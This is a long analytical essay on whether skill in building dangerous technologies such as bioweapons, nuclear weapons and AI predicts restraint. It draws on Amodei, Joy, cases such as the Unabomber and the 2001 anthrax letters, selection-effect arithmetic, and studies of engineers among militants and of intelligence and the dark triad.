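# Does technical mastery predict ethical restraint among the builders of dangerous technology?

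## The assumption and its four premises

Many people assume that anyone skilled enough to build the most dangerous technologies is unlikely to misuse them, whether because of character or understanding. The assumption matters because small numbers of specialists have done the decisive work on such technologies: chemists on poison gas, physicists on the atomic bomb, biologists on weaponised disease, and now computer scientists on artificial intelligence (AI). If their skill comes with ethical restraint, a society can leave much to their judgement; otherwise, it has to rely more on laws, inspections and company rules.

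Technical mastery means skill and knowledge at or near the front of a technical field, as shown by a person's work, rank or standing among peers. It differs from a high score on an intelligence test, which many people achieve without mastering any technical field. A frontier builder is someone who does original technical work on the most powerful technology of the time. The term includes the physicists who designed the first atomic bomb but not the officers who later guarded the bombs.

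The belief that scientists are morally better than other people once had a religious basis. In *The Virtue of Scientific Thinking*, the historian of science Steven Shapin (2015) describes how natural philosophers of the seventeenth century treated nature as a second book written by God, which brought them closer to him as they studied it. The chemist Robert Boyle worked in his laboratory on Sundays because he regarded the work as worship. This religious basis eroded slowly, and Shapin places its end with Darwin and the scientific naturalists of the late nineteenth century, whose picture of nature held no moral lessons. In 1917 the sociologist Max Weber told students in Munich that his scientific knowledge gave him no authority to tell them how to act. According to a 2009 review of Shapin's work in the London Review of Books, the view that scientists are morally ordinary became commonplace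 after the Second World War.

The older view survived. In his lecture *The Two Cultures*, C. P. Snow (1959), who trained as a scientist and became a novelist, called scientists morally "the soundest group of intellectuals we have" and said that science itself has a moral component. Snow knew many scientists, but he offered no measurement. And he mostly praised their readiness to act, describing them as impatient to see whether anyone could do something about hunger and early death. That readiness is a virtue, but it is different from restraint, and impatience may well work against restraint.

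In *Science, Scientists, and Politics*, Robert Hutchins (1963) rejected Snow's view by name. Hutchins, who had run the University of Chicago, thought that professors were somewhat worse than other people and that scientists were somewhat worse than other professors. He was half joking, and his evidence was anecdotal. For example, the head of a science department had told him that they could not appoint a leading astronomer because the man was Indian and black. The exchange leaves the question roughly where it started, because two experienced observers had opposite impressions.

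### Joy, Amodei and the lone attacker

A more recent argument requires only that very few experts want to kill large numbers of people, not that experts are virtuous.

*Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000) set out the problem by comparing the weapons of the twentieth century with the technologies Bill Joy expected in the twenty-first. Joy was chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems and a frontier builder himself, having played a large part in developing the Unix operating system and several microprocessors. He argued that nuclear weapons had required rare materials and closely guarded information, and that biological and chemical programmes had tended to need large-scale activity. Genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics would need no big facilities or rare materials, only knowledge, and their products might copy themselves. Joy feared a "surprising and terrible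 empowerment of extreme individuals". He proposed relinquishment, in which humanity would give up certain lines of research altogether.

Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, quotes that passage and builds on it in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*. He thinks relinquishment is too pessimistic an answer, but he accepts Joy's framing of the danger. Large-scale destruction takes both motive and ability, so the risk from single individuals and small groups stays fairly low as long as only a small set of highly trained people have the ability.

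Amodei also suggests that ability and motive "may even be negatively correlated". In his view, someone able to release a plague probably has a doctorate in molecular biology, unusual resourcefulness, a promising career, a stable and disciplined personality and a lot to lose. Such a person would need pure malice, intense grievance or instability to want to kill a huge number of people for no personal benefit. He names several exceptions.

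The psychologist Steven Pinker (2018) had reasoned similarly in *Enlightenment now*, narrowing the population in four steps: to people who want mass murder, then to those competent to make an effective weapon, then to those whose schemes work, and finally to those whose success ends civilisation. Amodei's suggestion concerns the second step. Let A be having the ability and M having the motive. If the two were independent, the share of would-be killers with the ability, P(A given M), would equal the share in the whole population, P(A). A negative correlation makes P(A given M) smaller than P(A), which is the same as saying that able people have the motive less often than people in general.

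Studies have found many terrorists to be relatively well educated, which seems to contradict the claim that skilled people are less likely to want to carry out an attack. Amodei answers this objection in a footnote, and invented numbers make his answer easier to follow. In a country of 100 million adults, imagine that one million have the skill for a mass-casualty attack. One skilled person in 100,000 has the motive, compared with one in 10,000 of everyone else, so 10 skilled people and 9,900 unskilled people want to attack. Only the 10 can succeed, so every successful attacker is highly skilled, even though skilled people are ten times less likely to have the motive. If an AI system supplied the missing skill, the number of people with both motive and ability would rise from 10 to 9,910. This is the danger Amodei is writing about, and he mentions the good character of virologists mainly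 to show what society would lose.

Several biosecurity specialists share the starting point. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, a 2026 article, reports that American universities award nearly 10,000 doctorates a year in the biological and biomedical sciences, while the anthrax letters of 2001, which killed five people, remain the deadliest biological attack in modern US history. Steph Batalis of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told the reporter that having the skills does not necessarily translate into wanting to use them that way. The figures support the view that murderous biologists are rare, but they provide little evidence on whether skill predicts restraint, because murderous intent is rare in every occupation and people who want to start a plague but lack the skills don't appear in the statistics. Most of the specialists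 Transformer interviewed were more worried about sophisticated attackers than about novices, since a disgruntled virology postdoc with AI help is more likely to succeed than an untrained person with the same help.

### From attackers to builders

Amodei's argument covers individuals and small groups. He leaves governments for a later part of the essay, where he ranks the actors who might use AI to seize or abuse power. AI companies come fourth, behind the Chinese Communist Party, democracies that are competitive in AI, and undemocratic countries with large data centres. He finds it awkward to include AI companies because he runs one, and he wants their governance to receive a lot of scrutiny. He never offers the virologist's stable personality as a reason to trust the people who work for him.

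Still, a reader who accepts that a trained virologist is unlikely to release a plague may easily come to trust trained virologists to act responsibly in general, and then to trust the staff of a weapons laboratory or an AI company in the same way. Some security experts make a more limited version of this generalization when they count on biologists to help prevent the misuse of biology.

Extending the argument from Amodei's attacker to an employee of a weapons programme changes both the deed and the incentives. The attacker commits mass murder for no gain, whereas the employee does paid and often honoured work, usually in the belief that it protects somebody. A promising career and a lot to lose deter the virologist from murder, but they give the employee a reason to continue, because holding back would put that career at risk.

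Malice needs to be defined narrowly, as wanting mass harm for its own sake or out of grievance. Someone who accepts harm for a cause they think good acts without malice, however many people die. The most common such cause in the history of weapons research is probably the fear of a worse party. This fear leads to the race argument, which holds that one should build a dangerous thing because a worse party will otherwise build it first. Amodei makes the factual part of this argument when he writes that if one company does not build powerful AI, others will do so nearly as fast, and that if every company in the democracies stopped, authoritarian countries would carry on. He draws the moderate conclusion that democracies should deny their rivals advanced chips and use the lead to build more carefully. But a researcher persuaded by the race argument can keep building while seeing the danger clearly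 and wishing nobody harm.

Spelled out, the stretched argument has four premises.

1. Highly skilled people rarely want mass harm.
2. Ability or training strengthens moral concern and conduct.
3. People without malice who see that their work is dangerous will hold back.
4. Enough of them holding back will stop the work or change it.

If premise 1 is false and skilled people want mass harm as often as anyone else, then every graduating class of virologists adds possible attackers, and laboratories have to screen and watch their own staff far more closely. Even a small error in this premise is serious, because one person who wants mass harm may be enough to cause it.

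The failure of premise 2 would do less damage. An employer could not infer anything about experts' consciences from their mastery, but experts might still be as decent as other people, and that might be enough to make them stop. They would lose the moral grounds for having a larger say than anyone else, though they could still claim to know the facts better.

Premise 3 matters most for builders because it connects what people feel to what they do. If it fails, decent people build terrible things, and evidence that a programme's staff bear nobody ill will is no comfort. Joy gives one reason to expect it to fail: he thinks scientists and technologists commonly miss the consequences of their inventions while in the "rapture of discovery", and that a project can continue after its original purpose has gone. The race argument gives another reason, which applies even to people who have understood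 the consequences.

Premise 4 can fail even when all the others hold, because other people may replace the experts who hold back at real sacrifice to themselves. How likely that is depends on how many people the work needs. If any one of 300 people could do the work alone, and each would decline with a probability of 99 per cent, independently of the rest, the chance that all 300 decline is 0.99^300, or about 5 per cent. Someone would almost certainly do the work. But if a project needed most of the 300 at once, a modest number of refusals could cripple it. Amodei relies on something like this second case when he observes that autocrats have always needed people to carry out their orders, and that people often have limits to how inhumane they are willing to be. He worries that AI will remove the need for those people.

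### What counts as restraint

Restraint means acting to avoid or limit harm from one's own technical work when doing so requires some sacrifice. Worrying about the work or privately calling it frightening does not qualify. Restraint takes four forms, and one invented example can illustrate them all. In it, a defence contractor is developing a land mine that moves by itself and chooses its own targets.

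Refusal means declining, for moral reasons, to join a project. For example, a guidance engineer turns down a well-paid post on the mine project because she expects the mine to kill farmers.

Exit means leaving a project on moral grounds after joining it. For example, a programmer who has spent two years on the mine's software resigns when he learns which army has ordered it. If he had left for a better salary, the project would still have lost him, but we would learn nothing about his restraint.

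Dissent is objecting to a project or its use while still working on it. For example, a sensor specialist stays in her job and presses the directors to make every mine switch itself off after thirty days, knowing that she will probably be denied a promotion for persisting.

Disclosure means telling outsiders, against the employer's wishes, about harmful or unlawful work. For example, a test engineer might find that the switch-off mechanism does not work and send the results to a parliamentary committee after his managers have ordered him to keep quiet.

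Restraint, under this definition, may or may not be the right choice. If the race argument is sound in a particular case, refusing may let someone worse do the work, but it is still restraint. An engineer who joins the mine project to make the weapon more accurate, reasoning that a rival's mine would be cruder, may be doing good, but he does not show restraint until he risks something to limit the harm.

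### Predicting restraint and causing it

Mastery could predict restraint without causing it. Shapin asks separately whether something scientists know makes them better people, and whether science recruits people who were already better. Either could make scientists seem like better people to an outsider.

Perhaps neither knowledge nor recruitment has much to do with scientists' good conduct. In *The Normative Structure of Science*, the sociologist Robert Merton (1942) considered why fraud seemed nearly absent from science. Some people had credited the personal qualities of scientists, but Merton knew of "no satisfactory evidence" that science draws on people of unusual integrity. He thought it more plausible that scientists behave well because fellow experts check their results, perhaps more rigorously than in any other field. Hutchins gave much the same explanation less respectfully, saying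 that a scientist who can cheat his wife and his grocer every day would be a fool to cheat in print, where his reputation is at stake.

If training causes restraint, teaching more people to a high level should spread it. If restraint comes from who is recruited, teaching more people could make it less common in the field, because a wider or quicker route in may admit people whom the old route kept out. If it comes from scrutiny by peers, it should fade wherever peers cannot see the work.

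Amodei's argument requires only that technical ability predict restraint, even if scientific training never improved anybody's morals. The years of work needed for a doctorate in virology may filter out people who lack discipline, and they leave those who finish with a career to protect. Amodei expects AI to break this correlation because a model that guides a stranger through the laboratory steps provides the ability without the years of filtering or the career. Merton's explanation is weak for a different reason. Peer review tests whether a result is true, not whether anyone should have pursued it, and scientists outside a secret weapons laboratory cannot test its results at all.

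## What would count as evidence

Written as a comparison of two probabilities, the assumption is that

P(restraint | high mastery) > P(restraint | lower mastery)

among people who face the same choice. The vertical bar means "given", so the left side is the share of highly skilled people who show restraint, and the right side is the same share among less skilled people. The claim is weaker than it may sound. Suppose 12 per cent of leading chemists and 8 per cent of ordinary chemists would refuse to work on a nerve agent. Mastery then predicts restraint, and 88 per cent of the leading chemists would still do the work.

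Evidence would need to compare people who faced the same choice, because skill affects which offers people get. A technician who never gets an offer from a weapons laboratory has shown neither restraint nor a lack of it. A famous chemist may be offered more money and honour, but may also have better jobs to fall back on.

In a laboratory, researchers can give everyone the same offer. Schneider, Brun and Weber (2024), in *Sorting and wage premiums in immoral work*, first had participants report die rolls in a game where lying earned them money and could harm others. Groups of six then competed for jobs over 15 rounds. In some groups, the job was to give a client false advice, which would probably cost the client money and UNICEF a donation. In others, the advice was harmless. People who had lied for gain got the harmful jobs 26.6 percentage points more often than the rest, but both types got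 the harmless jobs equally often. Since the offers and costs were identical, the gap probably reflects a difference in conscience. The experiment did not measure skill, but a good test of the assumption would use the same design to compare skilled and less skilled people.

### Why famous cases cannot settle it

The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bomb. His exit shows that a highly skilled builder can exercise restraint, but not how often such builders do so or whether less skilled workers do so less often. Estimating those rates would require knowing how many equally skilled physicists had the same reasons to leave but stayed, and how many machinists and junior assistants left. Biographers rarely write about machinists who quit, so the well-known examples of restraint come mostly from people who were already eminent.

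Quiet refusals are even harder to count. An engineer who ignores a recruiter's letter usually leaves no trace in the project's files. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) point out in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* that a person may lack a dangerous ability only because they once judged it wrong to use and stopped developing it. For example, a gifted student who hates weapons may study ornithology instead and never become a weapons expert.

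Selection effects distort the evidence when some filter has already acted on the people being studied. Studying only the staff of a weapons laboratory makes experts look less restrained than they are, because it leaves out those who refused to work there. Studying only celebrated dissenters makes experts look more restrained than they are. Schneider and his co-authors met this problem in a second experiment, about guns, when one participant asked to withdraw on moral grounds and gave up substantial earnings. They had a research assistant take the participant's place and turn down the harmful job in every round, and they kept the case in their data so that the sample would still include the refusal. Historians cannot restore missing refusers to their samples in this way.

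Silence among those who stay is also hard to interpret. *Strategic Analysis of Dissent and Self-Censorship* (2025) models a person who wants to express a certain amount of dissent under an authority that tolerates only a limited amount. If every offence above the limit brings the same punishment, the person does best either to dissent exactly as much as the authority allows or to dissent in full and risk punishment. The choice depends on the person's boldness and on how likely the authority is to notice. A quiet staff may therefore include many people who object strongly. For the same reason, the number of AI company employees who sign an open letter partly depends on how much they expect signing to harm them.

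### Three invented examples

The projects and laboratories in these examples are invented, as are all numbers not credited to a source.

Suppose a weapons project needs 200 people, and 1,000 people have the skills to do the work. If half of them refuse, the project still has 500 candidates. Posts stay empty only if more than 80 per cent refuse, so the project can be fully staffed even when most qualified people refuse to join.

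Surveys of people entering technical work find nothing close to 80 per cent. *Cost-of-Ethics Crisis* (Abdalla, Abdalla and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 129 computer science students and recent graduates in Canada and the United States about their job searches, and some 30 per cent were concerned about military use of their labour. If the invented pool had the same views and every worried person refused, 700 candidates would remain for 200 posts. Worry often does not lead to refusal. Among respondents who had a concern and had applied to a company involved in the practice, only 55 per cent said that learning about it made them less likely to apply there. Many argued that the company would hire someone else. They may have given this argument too much weight, because they guessed that only 17 per cent of their field shared the concern about military use. The sample is small and students have not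 yet mastered their field, so the survey gives only a rough idea of the gap between unease and refusal.

A few refusals can leave a project short of staff when the skills it needs are scarce. If ten of the 200 posts require a technique that only 12 people know, three refusals among those 12 leave the project one person short. Mastery therefore matters even if it has no effect on conscience, because a master who refuses is harder to replace.

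Refusal can also make a project smaller or more expensive without stopping it. In the first experiment by Schneider and colleagues, reluctant workers drove up wages for the harmful job, and an average of fewer than four jobs were filled per round, while the harmless markets settled at six. In the second, simulated workers took any post that people left empty, so refusing could not reduce the number of harmful jobs done. The more honest participants still tended to avoid the harmful work, and those who had lied got it 21.5 percentage points more often.

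Suppose that each of n people could do grave harm alone, and that each would do it with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that they all hold back is (1 − p)^n, so the chance of at least one attack is 1 − (1 − p)^n.

| People with the ability | Chance that each would attack | Chance of at least one attack |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | about 95% |
| 3,000 | 1 in 10,000 | about 26% |
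| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | about 95% |

If each person with the ability became ten times less dangerous, but ten times as many people had it, the overall risk would stay the same. Experts could therefore be far less murderous than everyone else, as the assumption holds, and still endanger the world.

The group sizes are plausible. In testimony to the US Congress, the biologist Kevin Esvelt (2021) started from two million people with doctorates in relevant fields. He assumed that one in 20 had training in mammalian cell culture, and that one in 20 of those was practised enough to follow a virus assembly protocol. That leaves about 5,000 people able to make most known viruses for which a protocol exists. In *Delay, Detect, Defend*, he later projected that within a decade tens of thousands of skilled people would have access to the information needed to cause a new pandemic single-handedly. These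 figures concern ability and don't provide an estimate of p.

*Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* (Sotos, 2017) adds time to the same formula by giving each capable person a small yearly chance of attacking. The median wait for the first attack is roughly 0.7 divided by the product of the number of people and that chance. If the chance is one in a million, the median wait is about 230 years with 3,000 people and about 23 years with 30,000. The model assumes that everyone is equally likely to attack, acts independently and always succeeds. Real attackers often fail. They may also recruit one another, which would make attacks cluster. The chance of at least one attack would then be lower than the formula gives, but the attackers would have more help.

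Disclosure follows almost the same arithmetic, because one leak can expose a secret. Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, estimated the yearly chance of a leak per person from three exposed secrets: internet surveillance by the US National Security Agency; the Tuskegee study, in which American health officials withheld penicillin from black men with syphilis; and flawed forensic work at the FBI. His estimates ran from about 4 to about 245 in a million. For a laboratory of 3,000 people that keeps a secret for ten years, his formula gives an 11 per cent chance of exposure at the low estimate and over 99 per cent at the high one. Grimes deliberately overstated how many people knew each secret, which lowers his estimates. But he sampled only secrets that came out, so the true rate may still be lower than his estimates. He also counted accidental leaks, which don't show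 restraint.

Stopping a project usually takes many people, so it depends on how the typical expert behaves. An attack or a disclosure takes only one person, so it depends on the most extreme member of the group, and we can learn very little about that person from an average.

Support for a project can rise among its staff without anyone changing their mind, if troubled people leave and willing ones replace them. Suppose a project employs 200 people, of whom 120 are willing and 80 are troubled by the work. Each year half of the troubled people leave, none of the willing do, and the project fills the gaps with willing recruits. After one year it has 160 willing and 40 troubled staff, and after two years 180 and 20, so support has risen from 60 to 90 per cent. A researcher who surveyed the staff at that point would find 10 per cent troubled, although the share among everyone the project had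 ever employed was 31 per cent (80 of 260).

Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2007 essay *Evaporative Cooling of Group Beliefs* compares this process to a gas cooling as its fastest atoms escape. Sceptics leave first, and the average belief of those who remain becomes more extreme. The remaining members may then also change one another's minds. Sunstein's *Conformity and the Dangers of Group Polarization* (2019) describes how people who talk among themselves tend to end up with a more extreme version of their initial view, and argues that the effect can be stronger when members who dislike the group's direction leave.

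Exits reduce collective dissent more than they reduce disclosure. In the invented project, the largest possible petition shrinks from 80 names to 20. If each troubled employee has a 5 per cent chance of going to the press, the chance that at least one current employee does so falls less, from 98 to 64 per cent.

### The unilateralist's curse

An expert can also do great harm while trying to do good. Bostrom and his co-authors imagine a group of HIV vaccine researchers who accidentally create an airborne form of the virus. Most of them think publishing the discovery is too risky. One disagrees, mentions it at a conference, and the details soon spread.

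The paper calls this pattern the unilateralist's curse. Each of N people can take an action alone, and each wants to take it only if it would benefit everyone. Nobody knows the action's true value, so each person estimates it with random error and acts if the estimate is above zero. When the true value is negative, the most optimistic person's estimate determines whether anyone acts. The chance that somebody acts is again 1 − (1 − p)^N, but p is now each person's chance of making an honest mistake. Suppose the true value is −1 and the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. One person would then act mistakenly about 16 per cent of the time. With four people, the chance that at least one does is about 50 per cent, and with 30 it is over 99 per cent.

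In the malice case, an employer can try to lower p by screening out people with grievances, but that would not stop the vaccine researcher, who has none. Better judgement would help in the researcher's case, so mastery could reduce harm even if it had no link to character. If expertise halved the typical error, the chance of a mistaken release by a group of five would fall from about 58 to 11 per cent. But technical expertise probably improves estimates of whether a device will work more than estimates of what a government will do with it.

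Bostrom and colleagues recommend that people in this position become less willing to act alone, for instance by deferring to a majority vote of those who could act. The reply *Rational unilateralists aren’t so cursed* argues that the curse does not affect all decision-makers, because people who know they are fallible will act more cautiously. Bostrom and colleagues agree in principle, and calculate how much stronger the apparent case for acting should be as the group grows, but they doubt that real people can do the calculation.

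Disclosure raises a harder objection. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret record of the Vietnam War, and most colleagues with access to them presumably thought he should not, so a vote would have kept him quiet. Bostrom and his co-authors concede that history does not clearly favour their principle, and *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* uses this concession against them. They reply that people may remember the lone dissenters who were right better than those who were wrong, which would be another selection effect.

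### Senior and junior people in one project

The fairest test available compares senior with junior people on the same project. They work for the same employer, in the same years and for the same declared cause, and all agreed to join, so they differ mainly in mastery.

The comparison has to use rates rather than counts. If 15 of a laboratory's 50 senior scientists and 60 of its 400 junior ones sign a protest, four times as many junior scientists have signed, but the senior scientists signed at twice the rate, 30 per cent against 15.

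Senior and junior staff differ in more than skill. Senior people often know more about what the work is for, and a junior chemist who has never been told the purpose of a compound does not face the same choice. A senior scientist with a reputation may have less to fear from the director, or may have more to lose. She can also object to the director in private, while a junior colleague may only be able to sign a petition, so a count of petitions will miss some of her dissent. Some laboratories promote people for loyalty or administrative talent, so standing among peers is a better measure of mastery than job title. Long-serving staff have also passed up many chances to leave. In the project where half of the troubled people left each year, anyone who had stayed ten years would almost certainly be willing to do the work. A researcher can reduce this last problem by listing everyone on the payroll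 before a controversy begins and following them all, including those who quit.

Where senior people know more and risk less by objecting, they should object more often even if mastery has no effect on conscience. A higher rate of objection among them is therefore only weak evidence that mastery leads to restraint. An equal or lower rate would be stronger evidence against it, provided the researcher had included people who left and looked for objections made in private.

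## Do highly skilled people less often want mass harm?

Amodei suggests that skilled people want mass harm less often than others. Testing this requires comparing the two groups, but discussions of expert attackers usually focus on a few notorious people.

### Kaczynski, Ivins and Aum Shinrikyo

Theodore Kaczynski, the American bomber known as the Unabomber, was an outstanding mathematician. He went to Harvard at 16 and in 1967 became the youngest assistant professor of mathematics in the history of the University of California, Berkeley, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *When the Unabomber Was Arrested*. Times Higher Education's *Not just a degree but despair, damage and death, too* notes that his doctoral dissertation at the University of Michigan had won a prize. Between 1978 and 1995, his bombs killed three people and injured 23. He pleaded guilty in 1998.

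Kaczynski gave two accounts of his motive. In the manifesto he presented the attacks as a defence of humanity and nature against technology. In his private journals he wrote that he wanted "personal revenge" and claimed no moral justification, according to the Los Angeles Times report *Unrepentant Unabomber Gets 4 Life Sentences*. When prosecutors quoted the journals, he told the court they were making false statements to discredit his views. He acted from malice in the narrow sense, out of grievance, if the journals are accurate, but accepted harm for a cause if the manifesto is. He may also have been seriously ill. A prison psychiatrist diagnosed paranoid schizophrenia, though she found him competent to stand trial.

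Kaczynski's case suggests that long training does not always filter out dangerous people. According to the same psychiatrist's findings, described in the newspaper's *Unabomber Psychiatric Report Released*, he dated the turning point in his life to 1966, when he was a graduate student and came to feel free to do things that were "daring, irresponsible or criminal". A year later he had his doctorate, his prize and his post at Berkeley. However, he did not misuse his expertise, because his speciality, complex analysis, is of no use in making a letter bomb.

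Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist at the US Army's laboratory at Fort Detrick in Maryland, had spent 20 years working on anthrax vaccines. The FBI concluded that he alone sent the anthrax letters of 2001, which went to three media offices and two senators and infected 22 people, killing five. He killed himself in July 2008 while the FBI was preparing charges, the infectious-disease centre CIDRAP (2011) reported. According to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. closes case on anthrax letters*, investigators argued that he had feared the end of his vaccine programme, which revived after the attacks. In Amodei's sketch, having a career to protect helps to restrain the expert, but if the FBI was right about Ivins, fear for his career helped to motivate the attack.

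No court ever tested the FBI's account. Ivins maintained his innocence until he died, and his lawyer said there was no evidence against him. Rush Holt, a congressman from the part of New Jersey where the letters were mailed, doubted that the case would stand up in court. A National Research Council committee then spent 18 months reviewing the FBI's laboratory work. The National Academies' *Science Alone Does Not Establish Source of Anthrax Used in 2001 Mailings* (2011) reported that the committee could not reach a definitive conclusion about the anthrax's origin from the scientific evidence alone. The committee called the science consistent with the FBI's conclusion but less definitive than the FBI had stated, according to the Associated Press (2011). The Justice Department replied that the committee had looked only at the science, and that the investigation as a whole had decided the case.

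Investigators treated Ivins's skill as evidence against him because very few researchers could have prepared the material. So even if he was guilty, his case is weak evidence that experts are more inclined than other people to attack.

Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious movement, is the best-known case in which trained scientists attacked as a group. Its leader, Shoko Asahara, attracted graduates of some of Japan's leading universities. Masami Tsuchiya, who had done graduate work in organic chemistry at the University of Tsukuba, led the production of nerve gas. Seiichi Endo, a former graduate student in virology at Kyoto University, ran the biological work, and Hideo Murai, who had studied astrophysics and worked in industry, oversaw the movement's science. Members released nerve gas in the city of Matsumoto in 1994, killing eight people, and on the Tokyo underground in March 1995, killing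 at least 13 and injuring thousands.

Asahara taught that an apocalyptic war was coming and that killing people could spare their souls from worse karma. The Tokyo attack was also meant to disrupt an expected police raid. A chemist who accepted Asahara's teaching could have made nerve gas without hating anybody, so an employer screening for grievances might have found nothing. Most of Aum's scientists were well trained, but they were young and had no great reputation in research, so calling them masters of their fields would be a stretch.

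### What a handful of cases can show

To turn the known cases into a rate, suppose that 5,000 people have had the skill for a serious biological attack for 25 years, and that exactly one of them has attacked. The 5,000 is about Esvelt's figure for people able to assemble a virus. The rate is then one attack per 125,000 person-years, or eight a year for every million capable people.

But a single event is consistent with a wide range of underlying rates. The 95 per cent interval around that estimate runs from about 0.2 to about 45 per million. If two in every million members of the general public would attack in a given year with the means to do so, the experts could be ten times less dangerous than the public or twenty times more, and a record of one attack would be unsurprising either way. If Ivins was innocent and the real culprit had no such training, the record contains no expert attack,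 and the lower end of the range falls to zero.

The list of attackers is also incomplete, because experts whose attempts fail unnoticed, or who are never caught, are counted as peaceful. Aum tried to use biological agents several times before the Tokyo attack, apparently without killing anyone, and the outside world learned of this only after the police moved against the movement. If Kaczynski's brother had not recognised the manifesto, nobody might ever have known that the Unabomber was a mathematician. Fame probably distorts the list in the other direction, because people remember a murderer longer if he was a professor than if he had an ordinary job.

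The share of unskilled people who want mass harm is even harder to estimate. Those who do may use a gun or a vehicle instead of a pathogen, so researchers have to judge which of them would have started a plague if they had known how.

### Engineers among violent Islamists

The sociologist Diego Gambetta and the political scientist Steffen Hertog compared the education of a much larger group of violent people with that of their peers. They began with 404 members of violent Islamist groups in the Muslim world, drawn from 30 nationalities. ASIS's *Engineering Jihad?* (2009) reports that they could establish the education of 284, of whom 196 had attended university and 78 had studied engineering. Engineers made up 44 per cent of the 178 university students whose subject was known, compared with about 18 per cent of male students in the countries concerned. The odds of being an engineer were about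 three and a half times higher among the university-educated militants.

Their 2016 book, *Engineers of Jihad*, enlarged the sample to 497 militants from Muslim countries and 344 born or raised in the West. The share of engineers in the Muslim-country group barely changed, at 44.9 per cent, according to a review by Cherif (2016). Times Higher Education's *Engineers more likely to be violent extremists, book claims* (2016) reports that extremists from Muslim countries were 17 times more likely than the general population to have a university qualification in engineering. This ratio is higher because the militants were far more likely than their compatriots to have gone to university, and those who had gone were more likely to have chosen engineering.

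A typical engineer is not dangerous under either ratio. According to an account of the research in The Independent, the probability of a Muslim engineer becoming a violent Islamist is "minuscule", though two to four times greater than for other graduates. If one in 100,000 other graduates turned to violence and engineers were three times as likely to do so, three in 100,000 engineers would become violent.

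Gambetta and Hertog rejected the idea that violent groups contain so many engineers because they recruit people who can build bombs. Only a minority of the engineers made bombs, and many of those in the Palestinian movement Hamas held management posts. This weakens Amodei's answer to the objection about educated terrorists, that successful attackers have to be skilled. Most of these engineers did work that required no engineering, so the demands of the work cannot explain why there were so many of them.

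Gambetta and Hertog instead proposed two causes that reinforce each other, the first of which is disappointment. Governments in much of the Middle East had encouraged bright students to become engineers, but from the 1970s their economies could not provide enough good jobs, and people who had won their university places on merit felt cheated. Saudi Arabia is a useful comparison because its engineers had excellent prospects. Only one of the nine Saudi militants whose field of study the researchers could identify was an engineer.

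Disappointment of this kind does not explain the Western militants, few of whom had been to university. Even so, of the 22 in the first Western sample whose subject was known, 13 had studied engineering. Gambetta and Hertog argue that personality explains this. In their view, engineering attracts more people who dislike ambiguity and want a firmly ordered society, and the same people find Islamist and far-right movements appealing. Left-wing terrorist groups in Europe, Japan and the Americas provide some support for this, since they had many educated members but almost no engineers.

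Critics have attacked both the sample and the explanations. Marc Sageman, an expert on al-Qaeda, pointed out that the researchers had left out Algerian and Moroccan groups, in which engineers were not over-represented. He said the Algerian movement was by far the largest and had killed more than 100,000 people in ten years. He also thought that militants arrested after 2003 differed from earlier ones. Hertog accepted that fewer of the later militants had degrees, but told ASIS that those who did still tended to be engineers. A review in Pakistan's Daily Times adds that South Asia is under-represented.

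In another review of the book, Saman Fazeli (2020) argues that extremist groups may simply have a higher demand for engineers. Fazeli also doubts that a degree reveals much about temperament in the Middle East, where class, gender and family expectations often decide what a person studies. Cherif finds the surveys behind the personality argument limited and notes that neither author seems to have spent time talking to militants. The excess of engineers is probably real, because it appears in many separate groups, but its size depends on which groups the sample includes. The evidence for the personality explanation is much weaker.

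These findings count against the belief that a technical education protects people from political violence. They are weaker evidence about malice among highly skilled people, because many members of these groups presumably thought they were fighting for a good cause, and an engineering degree falls far short of mastery. The pattern also does not extend to technical subjects in general. Students of medicine and science made up 23 of the 178 militants, or 13 per cent, compared with roughly 10 per cent of male students in Egypt and Jordan. This rough comparison suggests that scientific training made little difference.

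### Intelligence and the dark triad

Psychologists have studied three personality traits that come closer to malice, together called the "dark triad". Psychopathy combines callousness and lack of remorse with impulsive and antisocial behaviour. Machiavellianism is a readiness to manipulate others and a lack of firm moral standards. Narcissism is a sense of superiority with a wish to dominate. If able people had less malice, we might expect them to score lower on these traits.

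*A Meta-Analytic Review of the Dark Triad-Intelligence Connection* (O'Boyle, Forsyth and colleagues, 2013) combined 48 samples with 10,313 participants to test two opposite hypotheses. The "evil genius" hypothesis is that intelligent people exploit others more, perhaps because they can avoid the consequences. The "compensatory" hypothesis is that less intelligent people exploit others because they cannot succeed by more respectable means. The data supported neither. The correlations between intelligence and the three Dark Triad traits (narcissism, Machiavellianism and psychopathy) ranged from −0.05 to 0.03, on a scale from −1 to 1 where 0 means no straight-line relationship.

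O'Boyle and colleagues excluded prisoners and psychiatric patients, the groups in which psychopathy is most common. *Untangling intelligence, psychopathy, personality disorders, & conduct problems* (Sanchez de Ribera, Kavish and Boutwell, 2018) included them because leaving them out might have biased the result. Across 105 correlations and 27,094 people, it found an overall correlation of −0.07 between intelligence and psychopathy. For antisocial personality disorder, a diagnosis that depends more on behaviour, the correlation was −0.13 across 2,151 people.

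The largest analysis, *General Intelligence and the Dark Triad* (Michels, 2022), reached almost the same figure. It collected 143 studies and found a correlation of −0.075 between general intelligence and psychopathy among 34,253 people. The correlations for Machiavellianism and narcissism were both about 0.02, too small to distinguish from zero, though they came from only 1,901 and 2,634 people.

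A correlation of −0.07 between intelligence and psychopathy is very weak. Intelligence would account for about 0.5% of the variation in psychopathy, since −0.07 squared is 0.0049. If we picked two people at random, the more intelligent one would be the less psychopathic about 52 times in 100, compared with 50 by chance.

Small correlations matter somewhat more at the extremes, where mass murderers fall. If intelligence and psychopathy both follow bell curves, a correlation of −0.07 between them would put about 0.7 per cent of people with an IQ of 130 among the most psychopathic 1 per cent of the population. They would be about a third less likely than average to be in that group. It would take a correlation of about −0.3 to make them a tenth as likely as average.

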